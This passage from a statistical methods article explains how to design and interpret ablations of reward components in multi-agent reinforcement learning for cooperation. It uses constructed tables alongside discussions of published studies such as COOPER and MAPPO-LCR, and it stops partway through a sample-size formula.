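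Components are complementary when each needs the other, as in a second constructed table:

| | No inequality penalty | Inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation penalty | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reputation penalty | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Now removing either penalty alone lowers cooperation by 0.68, and removing both lowers it by 0.70. The two separate losses add up to 1.36, almost twice the loss from removing both. A team that divided each loss by 0.70 would credit each penalty with 97% of the same cooperation. Perhaps the reputation penalty gets agents to the river, and the inequality penalty stops them from leaving as soon as the first apples grow.

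The interaction contrast (cooperation with both, minus cooperation with each alone, plus cooperation with neither) tells the two cases apart:

- redundant: 0.82 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.10 = −0.68
- complementary: 0.80 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.10 = +0.66

With two components, the losses from removing each one alone add up to the loss from removing both plus the interaction contrast. Adding the separate losses therefore overestimates the components' joint effect when the contrast is positive and underestimates it when the contrast is negative. A team that has already ablated each component separately needs only one more arm, a population with neither component, to find out which applies.

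### When one component suppresses another

Components can also get in each other's way. Suppose the inequality penalty makes agents envious, so that they fine anyone who earns a lot, and the fines keep players away from the river. Constructed averages for this case might be:

| | No inequality penalty | Inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation penalty | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reputation penalty | 0.70 | 0.40 |

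The reputation penalty alone raises cooperation by 0.60, but removing it from the full model lowers cooperation by only 0.25, because the inequality penalty suppresses much of its effect. If the suppression were complete, so that populations with both penalties cooperated at 0.15, removing the reputation penalty would change nothing, and the team might discard the only component that could have produced much cooperation.

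The interaction contrast here is −0.35. The contrast is also negative when components are redundant, so its sign alone isn't enough to identify suppression. The team has to check the four averages to see whether adding a component ever lowers cooperation.

Some teams remove components cumulatively, first one and then the other, and credit each with the drop at its own step. The credit then depends on the order:

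| Case | Component removed first | Credit to the reputation penalty | Credit to the inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Reputation | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Redundant | Inequality | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Complementary | Reputation | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Complementary | Inequality | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Suppression | Reputation | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Suppression | Inequality | 0.60 | −0.30 |

In each case, the credits add up to the same total whichever order the team chooses, so a single cumulative table can look more conclusive than it is. In the suppression case, whether the inequality penalty appears to help or harm depends on the order.

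### Shapley values

Researchers can avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in the 1950s for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members, and it is now also used to divide credit among the parts of a system. Researchers start with no components, add them one by one in some order, and record how much cooperation changes when a given component is added. They repeat this for every possible order and average the changes.

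Two components can be added in only two orders. In the redundant case, the reputation penalty adds 0.70 if it joins first and 0.02 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is (0.70 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.36. In the complementary case, it adds 0.02 if it joins first and 0.68 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The inequality penalty has the same values by symmetry, and the shares add up to the totals of 0.72 and 0.70.

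Opposite structures have therefore produced nearly identical shares. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of what a component adds on its own and what the full model loses without it. The interaction contrast is the second number minus the first, which can't be recovered from their average. A reader who saw only "reputation 0.36, inequality 0.36" couldn't tell whether deleting one penalty would be harmless or disastrous.

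In the suppression case, the values are 0.425 for the reputation penalty and −0.125 for the inequality penalty. The negative value is at least a warning, but readers can't tell from it that the inequality penalty helps slightly on its own.

For k components, the Shapley value of component i is

the sum, over every set S of the other components, of [s! (k − s − 1)! / k!] × [C(S with i) − C(S)],

where s is the number of components in S and C is average cooperation. With three components, joining an empty set has a weight of 1/3, joining each single component has 1/6, and joining both others has 1/3. The calculation needs the average for every combination. A team that can compute exact Shapley values therefore already has the full set of averages, and should publish that as well.

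### Compensation during retraining

Two penalties can look redundant for different reasons. Both may shape behaviour in the full model. Alternatively, there may be compensation, where only the reputation penalty shapes behaviour in the full model and the inequality penalty affects behaviour only in populations trained without the reputation penalty.

In a hypothetical example, agents in the full model lose an average of 2 points per episode to the inequality penalty early in training, while agents trained without the reputation penalty lose 40. In the full model, the reputation penalty gets all the agents to the river so quickly that large income differences never develop. Without it, they develop, and the inequality penalty eventually corrects them. So the reputation penalty produced the cooperation in the full model, even though removing it lowers cooperation by only 0.02.

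Logs like these are suggestive but can be misleading, because a penalty can deter agents who rarely incur it. The team can get better evidence by copying a cooperative population and removing the reputation penalty in one copy. If cooperation falls and then recovers as the inequality penalties grow, the population has compensated. If cooperation never falls, either the inequality penalty was already supporting it or cooperation had become self-sustaining. Removing both penalties from another copy helps to distinguish these two explanations, since self-sustaining cooperation should survive that too.

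The 0.80 in the redundant table therefore comes from a different system, in which agents learned under one penalty from the start. They might, for example, rely on two full-time cleaners, whereas agents in the full model take turns. The difference of 0.02 is still a valid estimate of the effect of including the penalty in training, but not of how much the penalty contributed within the populations that had it.

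### Factorial designs and their cost

A factorial design trains populations under every combination of components present and absent. With k components this takes 2^k groups, or cells. A set of single ablations takes only k + 1 arms. At 40 populations per cell, the bills are:

| Components | Cells in a full factorial | Populations | Populations for single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 160 | 120 |
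| 3 | 8 | 320 | 160 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,280 | 240 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40,960 | 440 |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the factorial design, because every factorial run provides information about every component. Suppose a team can run 160 populations to test three components. Single ablations compare 40 populations with 40 for each component. A factorial design with 20 populations per cell compares the 80 that have the component with the 80 that don't. This difference is the component's main effect, averaged over the presence and absence of the other two. With two components, the main effect equals the Shapley value and hides the same information. To estimate the ordinary ablation effect from the same factorial data, the team can compare only 20 populations with 20.

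Fractional designs run only some of the cells. They save a lot, but some effects become impossible to tell apart. Take three components, A, B and C, and run only four of the eight cells: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. Each component is present in two cells and absent in two, so the design looks balanced. Now suppose, in a constructed case, that A never does anything, while B and C give 0.80 together and 0.10 otherwise. The four cells average 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the estimated effect of A is

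(0.10 + 0.80) / 2 − (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35.

A gets exactly as much credit as B and C. This design gives the same number for the effect of A and the interaction of B with C, so statisticians call the two aliased. The other four cells (none, A with B, A with C, B with C) would give −0.35 for A, and only all eight cells together give the correct value of zero.

Aliasing is less of a problem with more components. Half of a five-component design has 16 cells, and the team can choose them so that each main effect is aliased only with the interaction among the other four components, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. This works well if interactions among three or more components are small. That assumption is reasonable in many engineering problems, but riskier where cooperation may not appear at all until several incentives are in place.

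Another plan that needs relatively few cells is to run the full model, the model with each component removed in turn, each component alone, and no components. For five components this takes 12 cells. If removing single components has little effect but each has a large effect alone, some components are redundant. The reverse pattern points to complementarity. The plan doesn't identify which components are involved, but the team can use the results to decide whether to run more cells.

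The design should also vary the environment. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) varied 14 features of the game with 7,100 human players. It covered 360 conditions, although even two levels of each feature would make 16,384 combinations. Allowing punishment improved welfare by as much as 43% or reduced it by as much as 44%, depending on the other features. Ablating punishment in any one of those games would have given a clear result that did not hold in others.

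### Scales and ceilings

Whether two components interact can depend on how the team measures their effects. Suppose cooperation is 0.10 with neither component, 0.20 with only A, 0.40 with only B and 0.80 with both. If the team measures effects as differences, A adds 0.10 without B and 0.40 with it, so the interaction contrast is 0.30. If it measures them as ratios, A doubles cooperation in both cases and there is no interaction, which is an equally valid description. Differences are usually the natural choice when a decision depends on how much cooperation to expect, but the team should pick the scale before seeing the results.

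Some interactions depend less than others on the scale used to measure cooperation. In the suppression case, the inequality penalty raises cooperation without the reputation penalty and lowers it with the reputation penalty. No rescaling that preserves the order of cooperation levels can remove that reversal. The redundant and complementary cases have no such reversal, so a sufficiently unusual rescaling of this kind could remove their interactions. Both interactions remain on the log-odds scale, a common alternative, where the contrasts are −3.45 and +3.17 respectively.

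The ceiling on the cooperation measure is a more practical worry. In the redundant case, each penalty adds 0.70 on its own, so adding both gains to the baseline would give 1.50. A share can't exceed 1, so the contrast could not have been higher than −0.50, whatever the penalties did together. The ceiling therefore accounts for at least 0.50 of the apparent redundancy. Five of the six LR2 games had a similar problem. To avoid the ceiling, a team can make the game harder or reduce both weights until neither component succeeds alone. It can also use a measure that is less likely to reach its maximum, such as the amount of waste removed.

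Thresholds create the opposite illusion, making penalties look complementary when their effects on cleaning simply add up. Suppose a group cleans for 100 steps with neither penalty, 150 with either one and 200 with both. Each penalty adds 50 steps, whether or not the other is present. But if apples grow only when the group cleans for at least 180 steps, collective return will be high with both penalties and zero in the other three conditions, so the penalties will look strongly complementary. The interaction in collective return is real, but it comes from how the river affects apple growth, not from the agents' motives.

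### Punishment, partner selection and reputation

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, came close to a full factorial design. Their populations had five agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds per episode and 2,000 episodes per run. They trained each combination 20 times. The study had three mechanisms:

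- Direct punishment, in which each player can punish its own partner after a round.
- Third-party punishment, in which an agent outside the interaction can punish a player.
- Partner selection, in which agents choose partners by reputation instead of meeting at random.

Each agent had a public reputation score. The score rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and fell by 1 when the agent defected. It also rose by 2 when the agent punished a defector and fell by 3 when the agent punished a cooperator.

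Most of the comparisons add or remove a whole mechanism, including the choices it gives agents and the points it deducts. One comparison changes only the reward. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, but punishing a defector also earned the punisher a bonus. With a bonus of 7 points, punishers lost 3 points overall, agents didn't learn to punish, and no combination of mechanisms led to stable cooperation. With a bonus of 12, punishers gained 2 points overall, and every combination led to stable cooperation. The bonus and the opportunity to punish are thus strongly complementary. They don't fit a four-cell table, though, because agents can't earn a bonus for punishing when punishment is impossible.

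All the other results use the higher payment:

| Punishment | Random partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperation didn't emerge, even when agents could use reputations | Not run |
| Direct | Lower cooperation than with third-party punishment; total reward close to the highest | Slightly more cooperation than with random partners, and steadier; highest total reward |
| Third-party | High cooperation; lower total reward than with direct punishment | High cooperation, reached a little more slowly |
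| Both | Highest cooperation, reached fastest; lowest total reward | Slightly slower to converge than with random partners; lowest total reward |

Partner selection helped populations that used direct punishment but slowed those that used third-party punishment. Adding third-party punishment to direct punishment raised cooperation but lowered total reward, mainly because agents kept giving up reward to punish cooperators.

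The ranking of the mechanisms by total reward also depended on how long training ran. With direct punishment only, agents at first punished cooperators and defectors indiscriminately, and defection stayed common until about episode 350. Populations with third-party punishment had the highest total reward until about episode 412, after which those with direct punishment overtook them.

Two further differences between the arms complicate the comparison. Populations with both kinds of punishment have twice as many opportunities to punish, so their extra cooperation could come from the quantity of punishment rather than the mixture. A population with two potential third-party punishers for every player would test that. Also, agents in the arms with third-party punishment could see reputations when they chose whether to cooperate, but agents with only direct punishment could not. Dasgupta and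 Musolesi deliberately gave each combination the inputs that worked best for it. This makes the comparison between combinations fair, but it means that removing third-party punishment from the combined system also removes reputations from what agents see when they choose whether to cooperate.

The missing cell, partner selection without punishment, is important because partner selection alone might support cooperation. If agents prefer cooperative partners, cooperators play more often and earn more. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation is not a strong factor by itself and works alongside other mechanisms, but their no-punishment arm paired agents at random. The runs with the lower payment partly substitute for the missing cell, since agents could choose partners and didn't learn to punish, and cooperation still failed. But in the main settings, at least 20% of punishment decisions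 remained random throughout training, so cooperators would still have received some random punishment.

In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) report nine economic games and judgement experiments with people in which third-party punishment undermined cooperation when the punishers had a profit motive. Profit may therefore suppress punishment's effect on cooperation in people, though it made that effect possible in the simulation. One plausible reason for the difference is that the simulation paid only for punishing defectors, so greedy and fair-minded agents had reason to punish the same targets, whereas people also have to guess why someone is punishing them.

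### COOPER: removing modules and leaving the reward alone

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a system in which agents learn only from the payoff of the game, so the reward has no reputation term to remove. Each agent keeps private ratings of the others, between −1 and 1, and learns two modules for updating them. The gossip module combines the agent's ratings with its neighbours', and the interaction module revises the agent's rating of a partner after they play, using their last two encounters.

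In the main ablation, ten agents on a network with a few highly connected hubs played a donation game, in which one agent can give up 0.3 so that another gains 0.5. The full system averaged a cooperation rate of 0.726 over six runs. Removing the gossip module lowered cooperation significantly, and cooperation never emerged without the interaction module.

Song and colleagues didn't train COOPER with both modules removed, but one of their baselines is close. Its agents use PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with the same settings and raw observations as COOPER but neither module. In a milder donation game, with a cost of 0.1 and a fully connected network, these agents ended up defecting. If they also defect in the harsher game, the interaction contrast is 0.726 − x, where x is the cooperation rate without the gossip module. The contrast is positive for any x below 0.726. The modules are then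 complementary, but not symmetrically, since only the interaction module can work without the other.

This asymmetry follows from how the modules connect. The gossip module receives only ratings, and every rating starts at zero. Without the interaction module, no agent's actions can affect a rating, so the gossip has no content. A reader could predict this failure from the diagram. A more informative arm would replace the interaction module with a fixed rule, such as adding 0.25 to a partner's rating when it cooperates and subtracting 0.25 when it defects. Song and colleagues already use this rule for the hand-written agents in their other experiments. The comparison would show whether learning how to judge partners matters, as opposed to just having information about them.

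The size of these ablation effects also depends on starting all ratings at 0. When they started at +1, the full system's cooperation rate was only 0.38, so no ablation could lower it by more than that. When they started at −1, the rate was 0.56.

A learned module's function can also change when the rest of the system changes. On the fully connected network, COOPER agents lowered a partner's rating by about 1 when it cooperated and raised it by about 1 when it defected, roughly the opposite of ordinary reputation. They cooperated with highly rated partners, so two agents could alternate between rounds of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A population that learns without gossip may well settle on another convention, and its interaction module would then serve a different function than it does in the full system.

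### Altruism and fairness in one reward

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, do change the reward. For two agents, each one learns from

u = (α·R_self^ρ + (1 − α)·R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R_self and R_other are the two agents' future returns. A lower α means more altruism, with α = 1 completely selfish. A lower ρ means more concern for fairness. For a constructed illustration, set α to 0.5. If both agents earn 10, u is 10 whatever ρ is. If one earns 18 and the other 2, u is 10 at ρ = 1, about 6.8 at ρ = 0.2, and close to 2 when ρ is a very large negative number.

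When α = 1 in this formula, u is the agent's own return and ρ has no effect. Switching off altruism therefore switches off fairness too, so an ablation can't include a cell with fairness but no altruism. The formula is neutral to inequality at ρ = 1, although Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 that way. As ρ approaches 0, the unequal pair is worth 6 instead of 10, so a team that set ρ near 0 to remove fairness would leave a good deal of it in the reward.

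In a difficult version of Clean Up with two agents, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, ten runs of each method gave these results:

| What agents learn from | Runs in which both agents clean | Cleaning actions per step | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
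| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Learning from the average of both rewards is the same as setting α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, so that row is altruism without fairness. It increased cleaning by 0.10 over selfish agents, but one agent did all of it while the other ate. The combined reward added only 0.02 more cleaning but raised the group's reward by 0.13, because the agents shared the work and cleaned more efficiently. Altruism therefore accounts for most of the increase in cleaning, and fairness for most of the increase in the group's reward. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* makes the related theoretical argument that uncalibrated altruism can conflict with the fairness that stable cooperation needs.

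If the inequity-aversion result is used for the missing cell, the interaction contrast is 0.31 − 0.18 − 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.11 for group reward and 0.03 for cleaning. This suggests that the motives are complementary, but the evidence is weak because the inequity-averse agents use a different formula and respond to past rewards instead of expected ones. The combined arm also used α = 0.3 instead of 0.5, after a search for good values.

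Wei and colleagues then varied each setting separately in Clean Up. With ρ fixed at 0.6, more altruism led to more cleaning and a more even division of it, until altruism became extreme and the division collapsed. With α fixed at 0.3, lowering ρ from 1.0 to −0.2 left total cleaning about the same but made both cleaning and rewards more equal. The fairness series is a good ablation at that level of altruism because it includes the neutral value of ρ. But varying one setting at a time can't show whether fairness matters more when altruism is weak or strong. The researchers would need to test a grid of combinations. In Harvest, they tested altruism in groups of two and fairness in groups of five, so their finding that altruism is more effective than fairness could partly reflect group size.

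### Does each component have a true share?

The four averages show how much cooperation to expect under every combination of components. People still tend to ask how much of the cooperation is due to each component, but that question may not have an answer.

The best argument for Shapley values is Shapley's proof that they are the only way to divide a total that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, components that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, a component that never makes a difference gets nothing, and if the outcome is a sum of two outcomes, each component's share is the sum of its shares in those two. Each condition sounds reasonable. Shapley values are also practical, because nobody can take in the 1,024 averages that ten components produce, and a single number for each component helps a team decide which to study further. When components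 don't interact, single removals, single additions and Shapley values all agree, so the shares are uncontroversial, and they are nearly so when interactions are small.

The main objection is that when causes interact, their combined effect can't be divided into separate amounts for each cause. A rectangle 3 metres wide and 4 metres long has an area of 12 square metres, but no part of that area belongs to the width. Requiring the shares to add up to the total assumes that such a division exists, which is the point in dispute. The orders in the calculation are also imaginary, because agents in the full model learn from both penalties starting at the first step.

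Shapley values also depend on how the programmer divides the reward into components. Suppose cooperation is 0.80 with at least one component and 0.10 with none. If the components are a reputation penalty and an inequality penalty, each gets 0.35. If the programmer instead lists the guilt and envy terms of the inequality penalty separately, and either term alone would raise cooperation to 0.80, each of the three components gets about 0.23. The reputation penalty's share falls by a third, although the agents, rewards and training runs are the same.

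The objections seem decisive when interactions are large. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition avoids part of the problem by listing interaction separately instead of dividing it among the causes. More specific questions also have definite answers. In the redundant case, adding the reputation penalty to a selfish population raises cooperation by 0.70, and removing it from a population that also has the inequality penalty lowers cooperation by 0.02. The average of the two effects, 0.36, does not match the effect of any choice a designer faces between those four populations.

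## Populations, multiple outcomes and the number of runs

A team has to estimate each group's average from a limited number of runs, whether it trains two groups of populations or sixteen. Runs take a lot of compute, but each one includes many agents and episodes, so teams may be tempted to count those instead.

### Why agents are not separate observations

Agents that learn together affect one another's behavior. If one free rider discourages the others from cleaning early in training, all five agents may end up defecting for the same reason. So when a team removes the reputation penalty from a whole population, the run is the unit of analysis, and the five agents together provide one observation of the removal's effect.

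*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a simulation that sends a million packets through one network. This is one experimental unit observed a million times, and treating the packets as a million units is called pseudoreplication. The remedy is to summarise each run by a single number and compute every statistic from those numbers.

Counting observations instead of populations can make a useless component appear to have a large effect. Suppose a team trains one population with the penalty and one without, then watches each for 200 episodes. With five players per population, that makes 1,000 observations per arm. Cooperation is 0.9 with the penalty and 0.1 without it, and a test that treats the observations as independent gives a p-value of practically zero. But if the penalty does nothing, and every population has an even chance of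 ending at 0.9 or 0.1, the two populations will still differ by this much in half of all such experiments.

Statisticians measure the inflation with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of observations per run. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 1 if all observations from a run are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than observations from different runs. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. With 1,000 observations per run and an ICC of 0.5, each run's observations are worth about two.

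Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, estimated this for populations of eight copies of a language model. The copies held 30 rounds of discussion about a budget, which shifted their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire. The ICC of that shift ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the highest ICC the design effect was 1.91, so eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. The dependence is likely to be much stronger where whole populations cooperate or defect together.

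A negative ICC is also plausible in Clean Up. If two agents in every population always clean and three always eat, the share of cleaners is 0.4 in every run. Treating agents as independent then makes the average look less certain than it is. Run-level summaries give the right uncertainty whether the ICC is positive or negative.

The 2025 Clean Up study trained only one population per condition, so its narrow confidence intervals describe how much groups from the same trained population vary. They don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers retrained both populations.

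Even when runs are counted correctly, they capture only the variation from things that differ between them. *GARDEN* (2026), which presents a system for designing rewards automatically, used ten seeds per condition but developed each reward only once. It notes that the seeds capture variation in training under one reward, but not variation between searches for a reward. Similarly, if a team tunes its penalty weight once and then trains 40 populations with it, those runs don't show how much the results would vary if the weight were tuned again.

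### Removing the component from some of the agents

Interference means that one agent's outcome depends on the treatment other agents receive. It is unavoidable in a shared environment, so researchers have to specify which agents lose the reward component.

| Who loses the component | Question the experiment answers |
|---|---|
| Every agent | How does a population do when nobody has the component? |
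| One agent | How does an agent do without the component when everyone else has it? |
| A fraction of the agents | How many agents need the component, and how do those without it affect the rest? |

The answers can differ sharply. A single envious agent could preserve the apples in Harvest, so removing envy from one agent in an all-envious group should have little effect, but removing it from all five should have a large one.

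Economists and epidemiologists study such effects with what Liu and Shaikh (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, describe as a two-stage assignment. The researcher first assigns each cluster of people, such as a village, to a treatment share, and then randomises individuals within the cluster to match that share. Field researchers have used these designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers and help with finding jobs, according to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026). For populations of learning agents, the steps are:

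1. Choose several fractions, such as 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and assign each run to one of them at random.
2. Within each run, draw at random the agents that lose the component.
3. Train the population, then average the outcome separately for the agents with the component and the agents without it.

Let K(s) be the average outcome of agents that keep the component when a fraction s of their population lacks it, and let W(s) be the average outcome of the agents without it. The treatment here is the removal, so the effects are:

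- effect on treated agents: W(s) − K(s)
- spillover on the rest: K(s) − K(0)
- effect of removing the component from everyone: W(1) − K(0)

In this constructed example, each population has ten agents, and the outcome is the number of apples an agent collects per episode:

| Agents without the component | Apples, agents with it | Apples, agents without it | Apples, all agents | Share of agents who clean |
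|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | – | 300 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 290 | 400 | 301 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 60 | 100 | 80 | 0.15 |
| 100% | – | 50 | 50 | 0.05 |

When 10% of the agents lack the component, the lone free rider collects 110 more apples than each of the others and reduces their harvests by only 10 apples each. At 50%, cooperation has collapsed. Agents without the component still collect 40 more apples than those with it, but the spillover reduces the harvest of each agent with it by 240 apples. Removing the component from every agent reduces each agent's harvest by 250 apples.

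Removing the component from one agent would show that it handicaps the agent that has it and hardly affects the others. Comparing agents within the half-and-half populations would also show a handicap. Both findings are correct, but neither implies that the population could do without the component. An ordinary ablation would show the loss of 250 apples, but not that most of the loss occurs somewhere between 10% and 50%.

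Estimating the effect on treated agents also takes fewer runs than estimating the spillover. It involves comparing agents in the same run, so anything that makes a whole run unusually good or bad largely cancels out. Estimating the spillover involves comparing different runs, and takes about as many as an ordinary ablation.

Liu and Shaikh provide tests of whether the spillover is zero for every untreated unit, or no larger than a bound the researcher sets in advance. The test with a bound is more useful for agents in a shared environment, where some spillover is almost certain.

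Partial removal requires agents that can behave differently. Many systems train one policy network for all agents. If half of the agents lose the component, the network learns from a mixture of both rewards, and every agent behaves roughly as if the component's weight had halved. To prevent this, the team can train a separate network for each group, or give the network an input that indicates which reward an agent receives. The team should then use the same arrangement in the 0% and 100% arms.

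### Populations that end in one of two states

In one version of the running example, each population settles into either high or low cooperation. *Emergence of cooperation* reports a real case, in which 10,000 agents on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. When the temptation to defect is 0.42 or less, populations can reach full cooperation. At 0.47, some runs end with almost no cooperation and others with a cooperation level of about 0.8, depending on the random starting conditions.

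An average can hide the difference between populations that cooperate and populations that collapse into defection. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) analyses a game between AI developers and their users in which 38.6% of starting states lead to universal defection and the average cooperation rate is 0.54. If the collapsed cases contribute almost nothing to that average, the rest must average about 0.88, so 0.54 is far from the typical rate in either group.

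Now consider a constructed ablation with 20 runs per arm:

| | Runs that end at 0.9 | Runs that end at 0.1 | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16 | 4 | 0.74 |
| Component removed | 8 | 12 | 0.42 |

The ablation effect is 0.32, but no run is within 0.15 of its arm's average. The component raises a population's chance of reaching the high-cooperation state from 40% to 80%. Populations that reach it cooperate at a rate of 0.9 with or without the component.

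The same two averages could come from very different results:

| What the component changes | Full model | Component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Which state a population reaches | 16 runs at 0.9, 4 at 0.1 | 8 runs at 0.9, 12 at 0.1 |
| Cooperation within the high state | 16 runs at 0.9, 4 at 0.1 | 16 runs at 0.5, 4 at 0.1 |
| Cooperation in every run | 20 runs at 0.74 | 20 runs at 0.42 |

If the component only affects which state a population reaches, a designer could leave it out, train several populations and keep a cooperative one. That wouldn't work if the component raises cooperation within the high state.

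When both things change, the team can split the ablation effect exactly. Let q be the share of runs in the high state, and let H and L be average cooperation in the high and low states. Then

ablation effect = (change in q) × (H − L) + q × (change in H) + (1 − q) × (change in L),

where each change is the full model minus the ablated one, and each quantity without "change in" is the average of its values in the two arms. In the constructed ablation, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the change in q and nothing from the other terms. The split is descriptive, because the populations that reach the high state without the component may be unusual ones.

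Fisher's exact test suits counts like these. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 against 8 if the 24 high runs were distributed at random among all 40, which is p ≈ 0.02. With five runs per arm and the same proportions (4 against 2), p ≈ 0.52. Even with 20 runs per arm, the estimated shares of high runs are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 58% to 92% for the full model and 22% to 61% for the ablated one.

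To check whether there are two states, the team should start by plotting every run. Hartigan's dip test adds a formal check by measuring how far a set of results departs from any distribution with a single peak. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, which presents a set of test environments for agents with partly conflicting interests, Pant and Yu (2026) consider the test usable from about ten runs.

In one environment, extending the study from seven seeds to ten lowered the returns of four algorithms by 59% to 93%. The returns seemed to form two clusters with a gap between them. The dip test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak for two of the algorithms (p = 0.004 and 0.005), but not for a third that looked similar (p = 0.35). Pant and Yu therefore claim that there are two distinct outcomes only for the first two algorithms.

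That rule sensibly guards against reading too much into a plot, but their description of the third algorithm's returns as having one peak goes too far, because 16 runs may be too few to detect two. They also reached 16 by pooling runs trained on different rewards, which can produce two clusters even if each reward leads to only one outcome, so in an ablation the team should run the test separately in each arm.

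A population with low cooperation may still recover later. In *Emergence of cooperation*, some populations near the threshold fall to almost complete defection and recover only after about 100,000 steps. A team that stopped at 50,000 steps would count them as permanently low. Continuing some of the low runs for several times the planned length is an easy way to guard against this mistake.

### The MAPPO-LCR ablation

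In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually thorough ablation of a single reward component. Their 40,000 agents occupy a 200 × 200 grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Each group plays a public goods game in which a cooperator contributes 1 and a defector contributes nothing. They varied the multiplier on the pot.

MAPPO is a standard learning algorithm in which one network estimates the value of the whole population's state during training. The component under study is the local cooperation reward (LCR), which is added to each agent's reward. It is the number of cooperators among the agent and its four neighbours, divided by four and multiplied by a weight, which is 3 in the main experiments.

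For each multiplier between 3.0 and 6.0, Yang and colleagues trained 50 populations with the component and 50 without it, for 1,000 iterations each. Cooperation at the end was:

| Multiplier | With the component | Without it | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 4.4 to 4.9 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 5.0 | 100% | 42.5% | 57.5 points |
| Above 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

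As with LR2's reputation reward, the ablation effect depends on how strong the dilemma is. The component lowers the multiplier needed for cooperation from about 5.0 to 4.4, and this is the result that holds across the whole range of dilemma strengths.

Most of this shift follows from simple arithmetic. A cooperator contributes 1 in each of five groups and gets back a fifth of the multiplier from each, so cooperating changes its payoff by the multiplier minus 5. The component counts the agent itself among the cooperators, so with a weight of 3, cooperating also adds 3/4 to the agent's reward. Cooperation should then become worthwhile at a multiplier of 4.25, close to the observed switch.

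Yang and colleagues describe the component as feedback about the neighbourhood that doesn't enforce cooperation directly. But much of its effect may come from rewarding agents for their own cooperation. An arm in which the component counted only the four neighbours would separate that effect from the effect of neighbourhood feedback.

By the same arithmetic, a weight of 2 gives a predicted threshold of 4.5, so removing the component at a multiplier of 4.4 should make no difference. Yang and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.5 to 10, and larger weights did lower the multiplier needed for cooperation.

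The average of 42.5% at a multiplier of 5.0 comes from populations that ended at intermediate levels, not from another mixture of two states. The standard deviation across runs was only 9.7 points, whereas runs split between 0% and 100% would have given about 49. The populations probably ended in between because cooperating neither raises nor lowers an agent's reward at exactly 5.0. Yang and colleagues attribute the spread to incomplete convergence.

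In the full model, populations ended in full defection at a multiplier of 4.1 and full cooperation at 4.7, whether the grid began half cooperative, randomly mixed or entirely defecting. Populations that began entirely defecting could still reach cooperation because their policy networks start out random, so some agents cooperate in the first round. The study reports these tests only for the full model, and only at multipliers some way from the threshold, which is probably where starting conditions matter least. The ablation effect at 4.4 could therefore still depend on starting conditions.

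Without the component, some cooperation appeared at multipliers below 5 once the weight on the entropy bonus exceeded 0.01; the main comparison used 0.001. Yang and colleagues argue that extra exploration helps populations leave defection. But the bonus also slowed the approach to full cooperation at multipliers above 5, so it may simply make agents cooperate at random some of the time. Reducing the bonus to zero late in training would show whether the cooperation lasts. The 100-point effect applies to one exploration setting, and a fair comparison would retune that setting in both arms.

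Whether the component is necessary also depends on the learning rule. At a multiplier of 4.4, MAPPO agents without the component all defected, while agents that copied neighbours with higher payoffs settled at about 76% cooperation with no added reward. So at this multiplier the component is necessary for MAPPO agents with little exploration, but not for every kind of agent.

Because all 50 runs usually agreed, many of the study's confidence intervals have zero width or are undefined. A zero-width interval overstates the certainty, since a 51st run could still turn out differently. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals in the same situation, because they keep a sensible width when every run agrees. If all 50 runs reach an outcome, the Wilson interval for the chance that a new run will reach it is 92.9% to 100%, and if none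 do, the interval is 0% to 7.1%.

### How many runs to train

Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds per configuration and considers 30 comfortable. The right number depends on the size of the effect and on how much runs vary. For a difference between two averages, the usual approximation is

runs per arm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²,

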